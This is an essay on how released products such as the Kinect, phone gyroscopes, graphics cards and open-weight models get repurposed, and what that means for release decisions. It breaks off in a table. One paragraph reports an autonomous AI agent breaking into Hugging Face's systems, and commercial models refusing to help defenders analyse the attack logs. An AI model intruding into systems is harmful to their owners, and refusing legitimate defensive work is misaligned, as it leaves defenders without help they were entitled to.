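# Unanticipated repurposing of consumer AI components and what it means for release decisions

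## What repurposing is and how components are released

Repurposing is the use of a released product for something its maker neither designed nor sold it for. Roboticists used the Kinect, a camera for video games, to give robots vision, and AI researchers trained neural networks on graphics cards. Accounts of progress in AI more often follow leading laboratories' announcements of new abilities. In October 2026 the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI announced the model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, compared with 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In the same year Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small, cheap computers, was selling an add-on board that runs language models without a network connection. The board made an existing ability available to anyone with $200 and a Raspberry Pi 5.

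Geerling (2026), in *Raspberry Pi's new AI HAT adds 8GB of RAM for local LLMs*, wrote about the AI HAT board on its launch day in January, when it cost $130, and was not much impressed by it in practice. Still, in November Papp (2026), in *Copilot Runs On Raspberry Pi, And This Time It’s Local*, pointed readers of the hobbyist site Hackaday to a step-by-step guide for running a coding model on it.

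### Repurposing and its neighbours

A component is a part that others can build into something else, such as a sensor, a chip or small computer, a program, or a trained model. A capability spillover occurs when the release of a component gives outsiders an ability they lacked before, without any advance in research. The Raspberry Pi board produces spillover without repurposing, because it is meant to run language models. Raspberry Pi (2026) also gives a broad list of suitable applications: offline process control, secure data analysis, facilities management and robotics. Even wiring the board to a sprinkler to keep cats off a lawn is arguably robotics, and so an intended use.

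Dual use differs from repurposing in that both the helpful and the harmful applications are plain before release. The developer of a model that finds software flaws, for example, should expect maintainers to use its findings to write patches and attackers to use them to break in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines dual-use science more loosely, as research and technology with beneficial applications that people could also misuse, regardless of when anyone noticed the potential for misuse. Under that definition, a repurposed component can become dual-use after release. The condition about prior knowledge is worth keeping because it distinguishes developers who had warning of the misuse from those who did not.

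Misuse is harmful use, whether or not anyone anticipated it. Early users of ChatGPT and Google's Bard got them to write malicious code, as Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues recount in *Beyond Release* (2025). Writing code was an ordinary function of both products, so this was misuse but hardly repurposing. Misuse and repurposing overlap when someone builds something harmful that the original maker never had in mind, such as applications built on image generators to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent. Plenty of repurposing is harmless, and some is very useful.

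An emergent ability arises in training, before outsiders use the model. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 to predict the next word of a text, and the model could also add small numbers, which nobody had set out to teach it. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that are hard to predict even with full information about the training. A developer can look for emergent abilities by testing the model. Repurposing requires someone to think of a new use, so bench tests of the Kinect could not have revealed that roboticists wanted one.

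*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes a case from July 2026 that is hard to classify. An autonomous AI agent had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts downloadable models. The company's response team wanted to use AI to review more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The commercial models they tried first refused because the material contained real attack commands, which the providers' safeguards treated as offensive cyber activity. The team finished the review with GLM 5.2, a downloadable model they ran themselves.

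It is unclear whether the defenders repurposed GLM 5.2 when they used it on log files. Its developers probably did not have this job in mind, but they offered the model for working with text of every sort, which includes log files. The more general a component is, the less its maker's intention helps to determine whether a use counts as repurposing. For a general-purpose model, it probably makes more sense to ask which uses the maker tested than which it intended. The commercial providers' safeguards, meanwhile, had classified a defender's work as misuse.

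### Unplanned, unforeseen, unforeseeable

Repurposing is by definition unplanned, but it may still have been expected. A use is unforeseen if nobody responsible for the release expected it, and unforeseeable if no reasonable inquiry at the time would have revealed it.

Phishing with language models was unplanned but widely foreseen. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) already cited it, along with spam, as a standard example of harmful use. Meta's language model Galactica is harder to classify. Meta put it online with a public demonstration, but took the demonstration down within three days, after members of the public pointed out risks such as disinformation. Meta may not have foreseen those risks, but they must have been foreseeable, because people outside the company found them so quickly.

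Showing that a use was unforeseeable means proving that the maker could not have predicted it, and whether it could have depends on how specifically the use is described. A maker might well predict that somebody will attach its cheap camera to a robot, but have no way to predict which robot or for what purpose. It also depends on how hard the maker looks for possible uses, since a maker who lets fifty outsiders try a product will hear of more uses than one who asks its own engineers.

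Whether a use was foreseeable affects what the maker ought to do. A maker that missed a foreseeable use could have looked harder, and the law on foreseeable misuse covers what a maker should have expected, not only what it did expect. Looking harder doesn't help with an unforeseeable use, so the maker needs a way to respond afterwards. Good uses can be unforeseen too. Solaiman and colleagues warn that a developer that admits outside researchers according to a list of priority fields may shut out contributions it did not anticipate.

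### What the maker still controls

How much control a maker keeps after release depends on what it handed over. After selling a sensor, such as a camera or microphone, the maker can raise the price, stop production, or change the next version and the software that reads the sensor, but the units buyers already have mostly keep working. Chips and small computers are similar, except that they need more supporting software, such as drivers and programming tools, which the maker continues to publish and can restrict by licence.

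A software library, ready-made code that other programmers call from their own programs, leaves its maker with less control. Copies cost nothing to make. The maker can correct the next version and set licence terms, but anyone who prefers an old copy can keep using it.

A downloadable model resembles a library in this respect, though the download is mostly numbers, called weights, which determine what the model produces from a given input. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are good. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. A model has open weights when its developer publishes them for anyone to download, run and alter.

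The holder of a copy can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small set of examples to change what it does. A clinic might fine-tune a model to write better medical notes. Someone else might fine-tune it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer cannot make either of them install a correction, as Bengio and colleagues point out. A hosting site can take the files down, which is a real barrier to casual users but does not affect copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere.

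Under hosted access, the model stays on the developer's servers and customers receive only its answers. The developer can monitor how people use the model, limit their use, block accounts or switch the model off. But Solaiman and colleagues note that a provider may change the model without notice, and that monitoring raises worries about surveillance and about sending sensitive data to another company. The developer's control is incomplete because some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which can override its safety training even when the customer means no harm.

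### From fully closed to fully open

Developers can keep a model secret, release everything, or choose something in between. In 2023, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face described these options as a scale of six levels, drawing on systems that developers had publicised between 2018 and 2022.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, and they may not know that the system exists | Google's Imagen |
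| Gradual or staged | More of the system at each step, with time between steps to look for harm | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A page or app for typing requests | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | A channel through which their own programs can send requests | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other part | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

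Towards the bottom of the table, outsiders can audit and study a system more thoroughly, and the developer has less control over it. How much outsiders gain depends on what is released with the weights, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also makes this point about training data, code and documentation. Solaiman treats who gets access as a separate choice. A developer can gate either a hosted or a downloadable model, so that only people it has approved can use it. Gating works badly for downloads because an approved user can pass the file on. Licences that forbid certain uses have a similar weakness, since the licensor cannot see what people do with their copies.

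Staged release fits the scale awkwardly because it is more a schedule than a kind of access. OpenAI moved GPT-2 along the scale over nine months. Stability AI planned something similar for the image generator Stable Diffusion, but the weights leaked twelve days after it first offered the hosted model. The open end of the scale is also less settled than the table suggests. Solaiman counts the language model BLOOM as fully open, while Bengio and colleagues put it a step lower because its licence restricts use.

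In Solaiman's sample, language models with fewer than six billion parameters (roughly, weights) tended to be released more openly than more powerful ones, especially those from large companies. Size now predicts openness less well. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that anyone could download its weights, less than two weeks after the announcement.

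### Release and access

In *Beyond Release* (2025), Solaiman and six co-authors argue that release determines whether a component is available, but its effects depend on access, the practical ability to use it. They divide access into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (interfaces, tools and user skill) and utility (including whether the model works in the user's language).

Their example is Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta with 405 billion weights. Stored at one byte each, the weights fill 405 gigabytes of memory. Running the model then takes at least eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes and cost about $25,000 each, for a total of about $200,000. At the original two bytes per weight, the model needs eleven chips. Long inputs require a twelfth, which brings the total to about $300,000, excluding servers and electricity.

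OpenAI has never published GPT-4's weights, but at the time anyone could use the model without needing the hardware to run it, for $10 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $30 per million output tokens. Llama is much more open than GPT-4 on the 2023 scale. GPT-4 would have been more accessible to a teacher with a laptop if other companies hadn't also offered Llama as a hosted service, at $5 per million input tokens and $16 per million output tokens.

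Better access also helps people with bad intentions. A simple interface lets people with little technical skill abuse a model, while high running costs deter some abusers. Solaiman and colleagues list such benefits and risks for each aspect of access, but they offer no method for weighing them against each other, and their prices are approximations from early 2025. They make a good case that release and access are distinct, but they don't establish how much harm or benefit a given barrier prevents.

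For the largest models, the gap between the two has become very wide. In *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, 问舟 (2026) puts the files of Kimi K3.1 Pro at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression, and concludes that a single machine with consumer graphics cards has practically no chance of running it. Even the compressed version would fill the memory of 175 Raspberry Pi boards. For the previous model, Kimi K3, Moonshot recommended at least 64 AI chips working together, according to Commey. Small models need far less memory. The smaller of the two open-weight models that OpenAI published in August 2025 runs in 16 gigabytes, which many laptops have.

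Access also keeps changing after release. Engineers compress a model, or distil it by training a smaller one to imitate its outputs. Hobbyists write tutorials, and hardware firms bring out cheaper boards. Each of these steps can make the model usable for people who could do nothing with the original file. Commey therefore proposes recording four milestones for every model: its announcement, the start of hosted access, the publication of the weights, and the point at which a particular group can actually run it. A national laboratory may be able to run a model long before a small hospital can, and the developer has limited control over when either becomes able to.

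## Cheaper sensors: the Kinect and the phone gyroscope

Sensors reach new users much as models do, when the price falls or someone opens the interface, which is the connection and software that other machines use to read the sensor's output. With the Kinect, both happened within a week in November 2010. Microsoft had designed it as an add-on for the Xbox 360 console that let people play games by moving their bodies, and hoped it would overtake the motion controllers that Nintendo and Sony were already selling. It contained microphones, a colour camera and a depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in view.

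Researchers had been using depth cameras for years before the Kinect. *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories* (Furman and Teodoridis, 2020) puts the price of earlier models at $10,000 to $20,000, compared with $150 for a Kinect at launch. The earlier cameras also had low resolution and worked poorly when the lighting changed, so Kinect buyers got better data for about 1% of the price.

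### From launch to open driver

The Kinect went on sale in the United States on 4 November. The same day, Adafruit Industries, which makes kits for electronics hobbyists, offered $1,000 to the first person to publish an open-source driver for it. A driver is a program that lets a computer operate a device, and until someone wrote one, the Kinect worked only with an Xbox. Torrone wrote in *Hack the new Xbox Kinect and collect a $2k bounty* that Adafruit wanted people to use the camera for education, robotics and fun.

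Microsoft told CNET that it did not condone the modification of its products and would work with law enforcement to keep the Kinect tamper-resistant. Adafruit quoted this in a post, *Microsoft isn't taking kindly to the bounty offer*, and doubled the bounty to $2,000. Slashdot's *Strong Contender Already For Adafruit's Kinect Challenge* (2010) reported that by 9 November the prize had risen to $3,000 after another statement from Microsoft, and that someone using the name KinectMan2 had posted videos of a Kinect's output on a Windows computer, but no code. New Atlas credits the first successful hack to a member of a group interested in gesture interfaces, who was withholding the code until a donation fund reached $10,000.

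Adafruit also published recordings of the USB traffic between a Kinect and an Xbox, so that people without a console could study it. One of them was Hector Martin, a Spanish computer science student, who bought a Kinect on the morning of its European launch, 10 November, and had a working driver about three hours after the launch.

The driver delivered colour and depth images. Martin's to-do list, which SiliconANGLE's *Kinect Open Source Drivers Finished* (2010) reproduced the same day, still included the motor, the accelerometer, the microphones and finding out exactly what the start-up commands did. The audio chip ran a cryptographic check that the Kinect was genuine. The depth camera evidently didn't require this check, since Martin could read it without using the audio chip.

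Microsoft at first refused to acknowledge that anyone had hacked the Kinect. Within ten days of the driver's release, it announced that it would not take legal action, as Furman and Teodoridis recount, and in 2011 it released its own development kit. That July, Schmidt described the openness as a calculated decision in *Microsoft Makes Hacking Kinect Easier*, a report for NPR, saying that Microsoft could have encrypted the system and chose not to. This explanation may be hindsight, as it is hard to reconcile with the launch-day statement, in which Microsoft boasted of "numerous hardware and software safeguards".

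At least one unplanned use of the Kinect, robotics, was foreseeable. Adafruit had named it on launch day, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, pointed out at the time that hobbyists had already done the same sort of thing with Sony's robot dog, Aibo. Microsoft may not have foreseen some other uses. In promotional text from November 2011, which Adafruit reprinted, it wrote that people had started using the Kinect "in ways we never imagined", such as helping children with autism and doctors in the operating room.

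### How infrared dots give depth

The depth camera consisted of an infrared projector and an infrared camera, side by side and a few centimetres apart. The projector cast a fixed pattern of dots, invisible to players, over the room, and the camera photographed it. Because of the gap between the two, each dot appeared shifted sideways by an amount that depended on the distance to the surface it landed on. A finger near the face seems to jump in the same way when a person looks at it with one eye and then the other.

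If the projector and camera are a distance b apart and the camera's focal length is f pixels, a surface at distance Z shifts a dot by d = fb/Z pixels. The processor measures d and calculates Z = fb/d. It can identify each dot because the pattern is irregular, which makes every small patch distinctive.

The Kinect's projector and camera were about 7.5 centimetres apart, and the camera's focal length was about 580 pixels, so a wall 2 metres away shifted the dots by roughly 22 pixels. Moving an object back by 10 centimetres changed the shift by nearly 3 pixels at a distance of 1.2 metres, but by only half a pixel at 3 metres. The measurements therefore got coarser with distance, and Torrone gave the practical range as 1.2 to 3.5 metres. Bright sunlight, which contains a lot of infrared, drowned out the dots. Izadi, Kim and colleagues (2011) observed in *KinectFusion* that even indoors the depth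 images were noisy and had holes where the camera got no reading.

Martin's driver passed on these raw images, in which every pixel held a distance. It could not identify people or track their limbs, because the software that did so ran on the Xbox. A programmer with only the driver could tell that something was 2 metres away, but needed more software to recognise it as an elbow.

### The research behind body tracking

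That further software used new machine learning. *Real-Time Human Pose Recognition in Parts from Single Depth Images* (Shotton, Fitzgibbon and colleagues, 2011) describes how Microsoft's researchers made it. They used motion capture to record about 500,000 frames of people dancing, kicking, running and so on, and kept 100,000 poses that differed noticeably from one another. Then they used computer graphics to turn the poses into artificial depth images, with 15 basic body shapes and random variations in clothing, hairstyle and camera position. Because the bodies were computer-generated, the body part at each pixel was already recorded, and nobody had to label the images by hand.

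The researchers used these images to train decision trees that assign each pixel to one of 31 body parts. At each branch of a tree, the program compares the depths at two points near the pixel and goes left or right depending on the difference. One comparison might show only that there is background just above the pixel, as at the top of a head or a raised hand. Each tree makes up to twenty comparisons in a row, and the program averages the predictions of three trees. It then finds where the pixels for each body part cluster and uses those clusters to propose joint positions.

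Training three decision trees on a million images took about a day on a cluster of 1,000 processor cores. The finished program could process 200 frames a second on the Xbox's graphics chip, at least ten times as fast as existing methods. According to Shotton and colleagues, no system on consumer hardware before the Kinect had tracked freely moving people of all shapes and sizes at interactive speed.

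So the Kinect needed new research to spread an old ability, and even its low price took engineering. In 2006, the depth sensor that the Israeli company PrimeSense was developing, which Microsoft later used, was still too big and expensive for a console accessory. The game designer Peter Molyneux recalled that a Kinect capable of running a game he had planned would have cost thousands of dollars, so Microsoft scaled the device back (Inverse, 2025).

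The claim is about right for the driver, though. Nobody discovered anything about depth sensing between 4 and 10 November, but by the end of that week any competent programmer with a computer and $150 could use it.

### What people built with it

Microsoft sold more than 8 million Kinects in the first two months, presumably mostly for games. Within days of the driver's release, hobbyists had used the Kinect to make a Roomba robot vacuum respond to gestures and map the rooms it visited. Artists used the Kinect too. Creative Bloq's *Creative Kinect hacking* describes Patricio Gonzalez Vivo's *Project Eden*, in which a Kinect measures the relief of the sand in a sandbox and a projector casts matching images of islands and sea onto it.

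At a clinic in Long Beach, California, Schmidt met a man who used a wheelchair after spinal surgery and did his physical therapy by reaching for virtual gems. Other researchers wrote about the Kinect's value for archaeology and for managing construction sites. Shotton and colleagues listed security and health care among the applications of body tracking, so using it to watch people would hardly have surprised Microsoft's researchers.

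The most impressive early result was probably KinectFusion, a system that builds a 3D model of a room as someone walks around it holding an ordinary Kinect. For each new depth image, the software works out how the camera has moved by lining the image up with the model so far. It then averages the new measurements into a 3D grid that records how far each cell is from the nearest surface. As the camera moves, the noise averages out and the holes fill in. The sensor could only resolve depths to a few centimetres, but the model of one desk showed a logo engraved less than a millimetre deep in the side of a computer.

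KinectFusion used no body tracking. It combined the Kinect's depth images with two well-studied algorithms and a graphics card fast enough to run them live. An earlier Kinect-based system had managed about two updates a second. Prolonged movement in front of the camera could still make KinectFusion lose track of the camera's position, so Izadi and colleagues added a way to separate a moving person from the background. A companion paper by Newcombe, Izadi and colleagues (2011) later won an award for lasting impact over ten years. Most of the team worked for Microsoft Research, so their success is weak evidence of what outsiders gained from the open driver.

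### How much of the effect came from price

Furman and Teodoridis tried to measure the gain to researchers more generally. They compared people who worked on motion sensing with similar researchers who did not, using computer science and electrical engineering publications from the four years before the Kinect's launch and the four years after. Those already in the field before the launch published 9% more than their counterparts after it. For people who entered the field after the launch, the increase was 65%. Their average rose from 1.07 papers a year to 1.68, while their counterparts' average fell from 1.09 to 1.02.

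The 65% figure is probably too high. The newcomers were defined as people who published on motion sensing after the launch, and people who write more papers have more chances to write one on that subject. Some of them may have been about to become more productive anyway, which would also help explain why their output on other subjects rose by 36%. Furman and Teodoridis attribute that rise to the new technology. A simpler count is consistent with their main result. Among authors new to the database, the share with a paper on motion sensing rose from 0.99% in 2010 to 2.50% in 2014.

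Furman and Teodoridis think the Kinect caused the increase more by reducing the expertise researchers needed than by saving them money. Before the Kinect, a laboratory had to write its own software to clean up depth data and trace movement, and for an established computer vision laboratory the price of a camera was small next to its other costs. They concede that newcomers might never have experimented with a $10,000 camera, and that they can't separate the two effects because the Kinect was both cheaper and easier to use. Teodoridis's earlier paper on the same event, *Understanding Team Knowledge Production* (2018), treated the hack as a sudden fall in the cost of motion sensing, which made it easier for specialists from other fields to join in.

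We can't calculate what percentage of the Kinect's effect was due to price without a comparison, such as a Kinect sold at $10,000 or a $150 camera with much worse data, but the individual projects give some idea. The Roomba and *Project Eden* needed a cheap depth camera and a way to read its data. KinectFusion needed both too, plus a good deal of research by its makers. Physical therapy games also needed Microsoft's body tracking. Price and an open interface probably account for most of the progress in robotics and mapping, but much less of it in applications that track a patient's limbs.

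### Speech from a phone's gyroscope

Phone gyroscopes had been cheap and open to every app for years before anyone showed that they could pick up speech. A gyroscope measures rotation, which is useful in games. The chip contains a tiny mass that vibrates constantly. When the phone turns, the mass also moves at right angles to this vibration, and the chip measures that movement.

Sound can disturb the mass too. Chip engineers treated this as a source of error and reduced it by making the mass vibrate more than 20,000 times a second, a frequency at which there is little sound to interfere. Michalevsky, Boneh and Nakibly, in *Gyrophone* (2014), investigated whether the remaining error contained enough information to recognise speech. If it did, an app could eavesdrop without access to the microphone, because neither Android nor iOS required permission to read the gyroscope.

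Android let apps, and web pages open in the Firefox browser, read the gyroscope 200 times a second. iOS limited apps to 100 readings a second, and most other browsers allowed only 20 or 25. Operating systems had these limits to save power. At 200 readings a second, a sensor can directly capture frequencies up to 100 hertz (vibrations a second), while the basic pitch of human voices runs from about 80 to 1,100 hertz. Higher sounds still leave a trace, because a tone sampled too slowly looks like a lower one. A tone of 280 hertz, for instance, appeared in the gyroscope's readings at 80 hertz, which is 280 minus the sampling rate. The result doesn't sound like speech to people, but a program can learn its patterns.

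For the main experiment, loudspeakers with a subwoofer played recorded speech to a phone at about 75 decibels, as loud as a loud conversation. Five men and five women had each recorded eleven words twice: the digits from zero to nine, and "oh". Michalevsky and colleagues chose digits because people read out card numbers and telephone numbers near their phones. An ordinary speech recognition program, retrained on the gyroscope data, got 14% of the words right. The researchers did better with a method that stretches and squeezes recordings in time to match them against known examples. These are its results on a Nexus 4 phone:

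| Task | Correct | By guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Telling men from women | 84% | 50% |
| Picking out the speaker from ten | 50% | 10% |
| Recognising a word from any of the ten speakers | 17% | 9% |
| Recognising a word from any of the five women | 26% | 9% |
| Recognising a word after training on the same speaker | 65% | 9% |
| The same, with readings from two phones | 77% | 9% |

The last two figures come from 44 recordings of one person, so adding the second phone let the method recognize only about five more words. On a Samsung Galaxy S III, which had a different make of gyroscope, the same method did no better than chance at recognizing words from the ten speakers. The experiment showed that the sensor leaked speech, but the method was far from practical for eavesdropping.

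The loudspeakers were also a problem. *Motion Sensor-based Privacy Attack on Smartphones* (2019) reports a later finding that live speech travelling through the air does not move a phone's motion sensors, whereas a loudspeaker can shake them through a shared surface. The 2019 study therefore used the phone's own loudspeaker, which shakes the phone's body whenever it plays a voice. It recorded the shaking with the accelerometer, a sensor for changes in speed, which apps could also read without permission. This threat is more realistic, since a malicious app could pick up the other side of a speakerphone call.

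### The limits on phone sensors

Michalevsky and colleagues proposed that phones pass on only frequencies below 20 hertz, which they expected to be enough for nearly all apps, and that apps needing more ask for permission. Google introduced a limit in Android 12, released in 2021, seven years after their study. An app without a special permission gets at most 200 sensor readings a second, according to a copy of the Android source code published by the e Foundation. Google could apply this limit to phones people had already bought, provided they received the update, because apps read the sensors through its operating system.

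The limit of 200 readings a second did remove information, because accelerometers in some phones were by then delivering more than 400. But the gyroscope had picked up speech at 200 readings a second in 2014. *EarSpy* (2022), a study of the vibrations from the small speaker that people hold to their ear, compared a OnePlus 7T's full rate with 200 readings a second. The program identified the gender of the person talking 98.6% of the time at the full rate and 91% of the time at the lower one.

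*AccEar* (2022), which reconstructed speech from accelerometer data, reached a similar conclusion. Its method could partly recover the audio at 200 and even 167 readings a second. The researchers recommended requiring permission for rates above 50, since the attack was much less effective at that rate. Google's limit also doesn't apply to apps that have the permission. In *From Profiling to Parameterization* (2026), a study of the same leak, the researchers' test app received between 404 and 502 accelerometer readings a second on phones running Android 12 to 16.

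## General-purpose chips: how graphics cards came to run AI

A graphics card helps with any task that breaks down into the right kind of arithmetic, whatever the numbers represent, while a depth camera helps only with tasks that involve depth. KinectFusion, for example, used a card built for drawing game scenes to calculate a camera's position. A chip's maker can therefore know exactly what the chip calculates without being able to list the tasks people will use it for.

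### The arithmetic behind pixels and neurons

A computer stores the colour of a pixel as three numbers, for red, green and blue. Suppose a game designer wants to mute the colours of a foggy scene. The graphics card can replace each number with a weighted sum of all three, in which the original colour counts for 0.8 and the other two for 0.1 each. For a purple pixel with the values 100, 50 and 200, the calculation is:

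```
| 0.8  0.1  0.1 |   | 100 |   | 105 |
| 0.1  0.8  0.1 | × |  50 | = |  70 |
| 0.1  0.1  0.8 |   | 200 |   | 175 |
```

The top row gives the new red value: 0.8 × 100 + 0.1 × 50 + 0.1 × 200 = 105. In symbols, y = Wx, where W is the grid of weights (a matrix), x is the old values and y is the new ones.

A layer of a neural network does the same calculation. The inputs x might come from a photograph or from the previous layer. Each row of W holds the weights of one artificial neuron, and y lists the neurons' outputs. The network then applies a simple rule to each output, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and passes the results to the next layer.

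The designer chose the colour filter's weights, but a network gets its weights from training, which is also mostly multiplying and adding. The program changes each weight in a layer in proportion to the weight's input times the error in its output. To find the errors in the previous layer, it multiplies the list of this layer's output errors by the same grid of weights with the rows and columns swapped.

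None of the three new colour values depends on the other two, so a chip can calculate them all at once, and do the same for every pixel. A high-definition screen has about 2 million pixels, so at 60 frames a second the filter takes about 1.1 billion multiplications a second. An ordinary processor has a few powerful cores, which suit long chains of varied steps. A graphics card has hundreds or thousands of simple cores that apply the same instruction to different numbers, but it helps little when every step needs the result of the one before. Language models produce text one token at a time, but each token takes billions of multiplications, many of which can run side by side.

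### Sums disguised as images

Until about 2001, game developers mostly had to choose from effects that a card's designers had built in. Nvidia's GeForce 3, released that year, let them write shaders, small programs that the card runs for every corner of a shape or every pixel. Developers wanted shaders for effects such as rippling water and realistic skin.

Researchers wanted to use graphics cards for more than graphics. In *Fast Matrix Multiplies Using Graphics Hardware* (2001), Larsen and McAllister stored two matrices as textures, the images that games wrap around three-dimensional objects. They had the card draw the textures on top of one another, multiplying the overlapping colours and adding up the results, so that each pixel of the finished picture held one entry of the resulting matrix. The program then read the picture back as numbers. This worked, but the card stored each colour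 in eight bits, which was enough for images but allowed only 256 different values, far too few for most science.

Graphics cards that could calculate with floating-point numbers arrived over the next two years, and researchers began using them to simulate fluids and solve equations. In 2004, Oh and Jung reported that a neural network for finding text in images ran about 20 times faster on an ATI graphics card than on a CPU. A year later, Steinkraus, Buck and Simard trained a small network on a graphics card more than three times as fast as on a Pentium 4 processor.

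This was clearly repurposing, and it was awkward. The cards cost a few hundred dollars, but a scientist had to learn graphics programming and describe every problem in terms of shapes and textures. Furman and Teodoridis thought expertise had been a bigger barrier than price before the Kinect, and the same was probably true of graphics cards.

### CUDA and the first large networks

At Stanford, Ian Buck, one of the three researchers behind the 2005 network, had also created Brook, a programming language that let programmers use graphics cards without dealing with graphics. He joined Nvidia and led the development of CUDA, which the company announced in November 2006 with its GeForce 8800 gaming card.

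With CUDA, a programmer writes a function in a version of the language C, and the card runs thousands of copies of it. Each copy has its own number, which determines the data it works on. When the card multiplies two matrices, for example, copy 5,000 might calculate entry 5,000 of the answer. The programmer no longer needs to know about textures.

Nvidia built the circuits needed for general-purpose computing into all its new gaming cards, although few players had any use for them at first. This made the chips more expensive to produce, but a student who bought a card for games now also owned a small parallel computer. Some researchers got cheap computing power by linking PlayStation 3 consoles.

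By 2009, Raina, Madhavan and Ng at Stanford were using graphics cards to train networks with 100 million weights. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, they reported speeds up to 70 times those of a dual-core processor, which cut the training time for one network from several weeks to about a day. Such ratios depend on how well programmers tune the code for each chip. In 2010, Intel researchers compared a graphics card with an Intel processor on 14 tasks, carefully tuning the code for both, and found that the card was only 2.5 times faster on average. Intel had an interest in a low number, but its point about tuning was fair. A researcher without months to optimise processor code would still have seen a larger gain.

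### AlexNet on two gaming cards

In 2012, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton at the University of Toronto produced the result that persuaded most of the field. They entered a neural network, now known as AlexNet, in the ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. The contest supplied 1.2 million labelled photographs for training. An answer counted as an error if the correct label was not among the program's five best guesses.

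AlexNet's error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, but a single network had an error rate of 18.2%. Training it took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580s, gaming cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. The network was too big for one card, so the researchers put half the neurons on each, and the cards exchanged data only at certain layers.

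One layer of AlexNet connects 4,096 inputs to 4,096 outputs, so its grid W holds 16.8 million weights. The researchers trained the network on 128 photographs at a time, so that layer alone required 2.1 billion multiplications per batch, before any corrections to the weights. AlexNet's result depended on the labelled photographs and several improvements in training methods as well as the cards. But its designers wrote that the size of the network was limited mainly by the cards' memory and by how long they were willing to wait.

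The saving was even greater for the largest networks. In 2012, Google researchers trained a network with about a billion weights on 1,000 machines. The next year, a group from Stanford and Nvidia trained one of similar size on three machines with graphics cards.

### What Nvidia foresaw

Nvidia clearly foresaw that people would find new uses for its chips, since it spent years making this easier and promoted CUDA for work such as seismic surveys, molecular simulation and medical imaging. Buck, who worked there, knew about neural networks because he had co-written the 2005 paper. But in 2006 Nvidia doesn't seem to have expected neural networks to outgrow all the other uses, including graphics. They were out of fashion, and the ImageNet photo collection did not exist yet. Nvidia did not release its own software library for neural networks until 2014, and its annual sales to data centres first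 overtook its gaming sales in the financial year that ended in January 2023.

It is therefore much easier to foresee that a part will be repurposed than to foresee how. To predict that it will be, a maker only needs to notice that the part does a common kind of arithmetic, costs little and is easy to program. To predict how, the maker needs to know what people in other fields lack and which of those fields is about to grow quickly. Nvidia made a lot of money by foreseeing that its chips would be repurposed, though it foresaw little about how.

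Whether AlexNet repurposed the GTX 580 is debatable. Nvidia sold the card to gamers, but it also supported CUDA on it and encouraged people to run whatever they liked. That makes AlexNet as hard to classify as the defenders' use of GLM 5.2 on their log files. In 2018, Nvidia started putting circuits made for neural networks into its gaming cards, so running neural networks on them was no longer repurposing.

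Cryptocurrency mining is a better example of a use nobody could have named in advance. Bitcoin started in 2009, more than two years after CUDA. A miner combines a batch of transactions with an arbitrary number, scrambles the result with a fixed formula, and checks whether the output falls below a target. If it doesn't, the miner tries another number. The formula shifts bits and adds whole numbers, which differs from the arithmetic used in graphics and neural networks, but each attempt is independent of the others, so a graphics card can run many at once. By 2010 people were mining on graphics cards, at first mostly ones made by Nvidia's rival AMD.

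Cryptocurrency mining later contributed to severe shortages of gaming cards, and Nvidia tried to limit mining on some models. In 2022 the company paid $5.5 million to settle US Securities and Exchange Commission charges that it had failed to tell investors how much mining had contributed to the growth of its gaming sales. A manufacturer may find it hard to count miners among its customers because they buy the same cards from the same shops as gamers.

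### What one gaming card can run

A chip can keep becoming more capable after it is sold, because programmers keep finding ways to get more out of the same memory. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks this on Apple's most expensive MacBook Pro, whose memory stayed at 128 gigabytes from May 2024 to May 2026. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many standard tests, the best open-weight model that ran on the laptop at a usable speed scored 10 at the start of that period and 47 at the end. The improvement was large, but the article's description of it as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months is dubious, because a score of 20 on such an index doesn't mean twice as much of anything as a score of 10.

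Three developments largely explain why consumer hardware can now run more capable models. Developers adopted designs called mixtures of experts, which run faster because they use only a fraction of their weights for each token. Hobbyists and companies got better at quantisation, storing each weight with fewer bits. One hobbyist compressed DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model with 284 billion weights, to 81 gigabytes. Better training also improved small models. Qwen3.6 27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored only one point less than the DeepSeek model and, at 15 gigabytes, fits on a good gaming card.

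In August 2025, Somala and Emberson of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated how far the models that can run on a single gaming card lag behind the best models available anywhere. Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500, has nearly 30 gibibytes of memory (a gibibyte is slightly more than a gigabyte). They set aside 6.6 gibibytes for the model's working record of the text so far and 2 for other software, which left room for about 40 billion weights at roughly four bits each. The limit was about 28 billion for the older RTX 4090, which the US government barred from export to China in 2023.

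They then collected scores for the best open-weight models within these limits and for the best models of any size. For each group they fitted a straight line to the top scores over time, and measured the average distance between the two lines in months:

| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
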